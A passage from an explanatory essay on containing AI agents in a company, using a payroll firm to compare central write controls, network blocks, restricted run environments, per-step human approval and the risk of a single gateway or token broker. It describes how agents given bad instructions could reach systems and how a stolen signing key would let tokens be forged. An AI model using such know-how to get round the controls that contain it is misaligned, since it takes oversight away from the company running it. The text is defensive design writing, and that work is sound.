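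Central controls also depend less on individual employees. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* explains that the company built its own controls on what agents can change because it couldn't rely on every employee to configure every agent perfectly.

The rule can also be too strict. An old server might hold only the canteen menu. If anyone may see the menu and agents can only read from the server, the company can treat it like a public website.

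### Where the agent runs

A company that stops trusting network location may neglect its network controls, but it should keep them. An address is poor evidence for granting access, but a blocked path still stops requests from an agent that has a valid identity and bad instructions. In Silverlock's example, the network would have blocked the connection to the processor even if a fault in the harness had let the call through.

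AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision* extends this argument to the machine the agent runs on. An agent on an employee's laptop inherits that person's files, credentials and network access. If it runs in a restricted cloud environment instead, the organisation can give it its own role and limit which systems it can reach. AWS emphasises that these controls stay the same whatever the model writes.

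If the payroll company moved an agent from a finance officer's laptop to a machine with no path to the payroll server, the agent would lose its direct access. AWS sells such environments, but a separate machine in the company's own building would work equally well. A cloud environment connected to the whole office network would provide little protection.

AWS recommends passing the user's identity along with the agent's actions, so that the organisation can trace each action to the person who started it. It doesn't propose network location as a substitute for identity.

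It also advises organisations to begin with agents whose every action needs a person's approval. Silverlock opposes approval at every step, arguing that people soon approve routine requests without reading them, as many did with permission prompts in Windows. Neither source measures whether this happens with agents. The payroll company could require approval only for changes to bank details, where a second officer has something specific to compare.

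### One service that everything depends on

A gateway, a broker or a policy service gives an attacker one valuable target. In *Delegation Without Trust*, the broker signs its tokens with a secret key, so anyone who stole the key could forge tokens. Beyond Zero would hold detailed information about what employees work on and which documents matter most. Silverlock's harness and network controls share a record of each task's permissions, so an error in that record could affect both.

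The old arrangement spreads the risk across many machines but does not reduce it, because an attacker needs to take over only one machine in the range the payroll server trusts. One gateway is easier to protect and monitor than thousands of office computers, although a successful attack on it would still be serious.

The company can also divide control among separate systems and administrators. The sign-on service can keep the key that signs tokens and let the gateway only check them, so an attacker who takes over the gateway can't create tokens for the expenses system. Different administrators can manage the policy service and the firewall. Silverlock recommends that the harness and the network fail independently where possible, and that both deny access when the shared record is unavailable.

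Denying access during a fault turns some security failures into outages. For the payroll agents, an outage is usually better, because finance staff can look up salaries by hand for a day. The company should therefore keep a tested way for staff to run payroll without any agent, even when the gateway is down.
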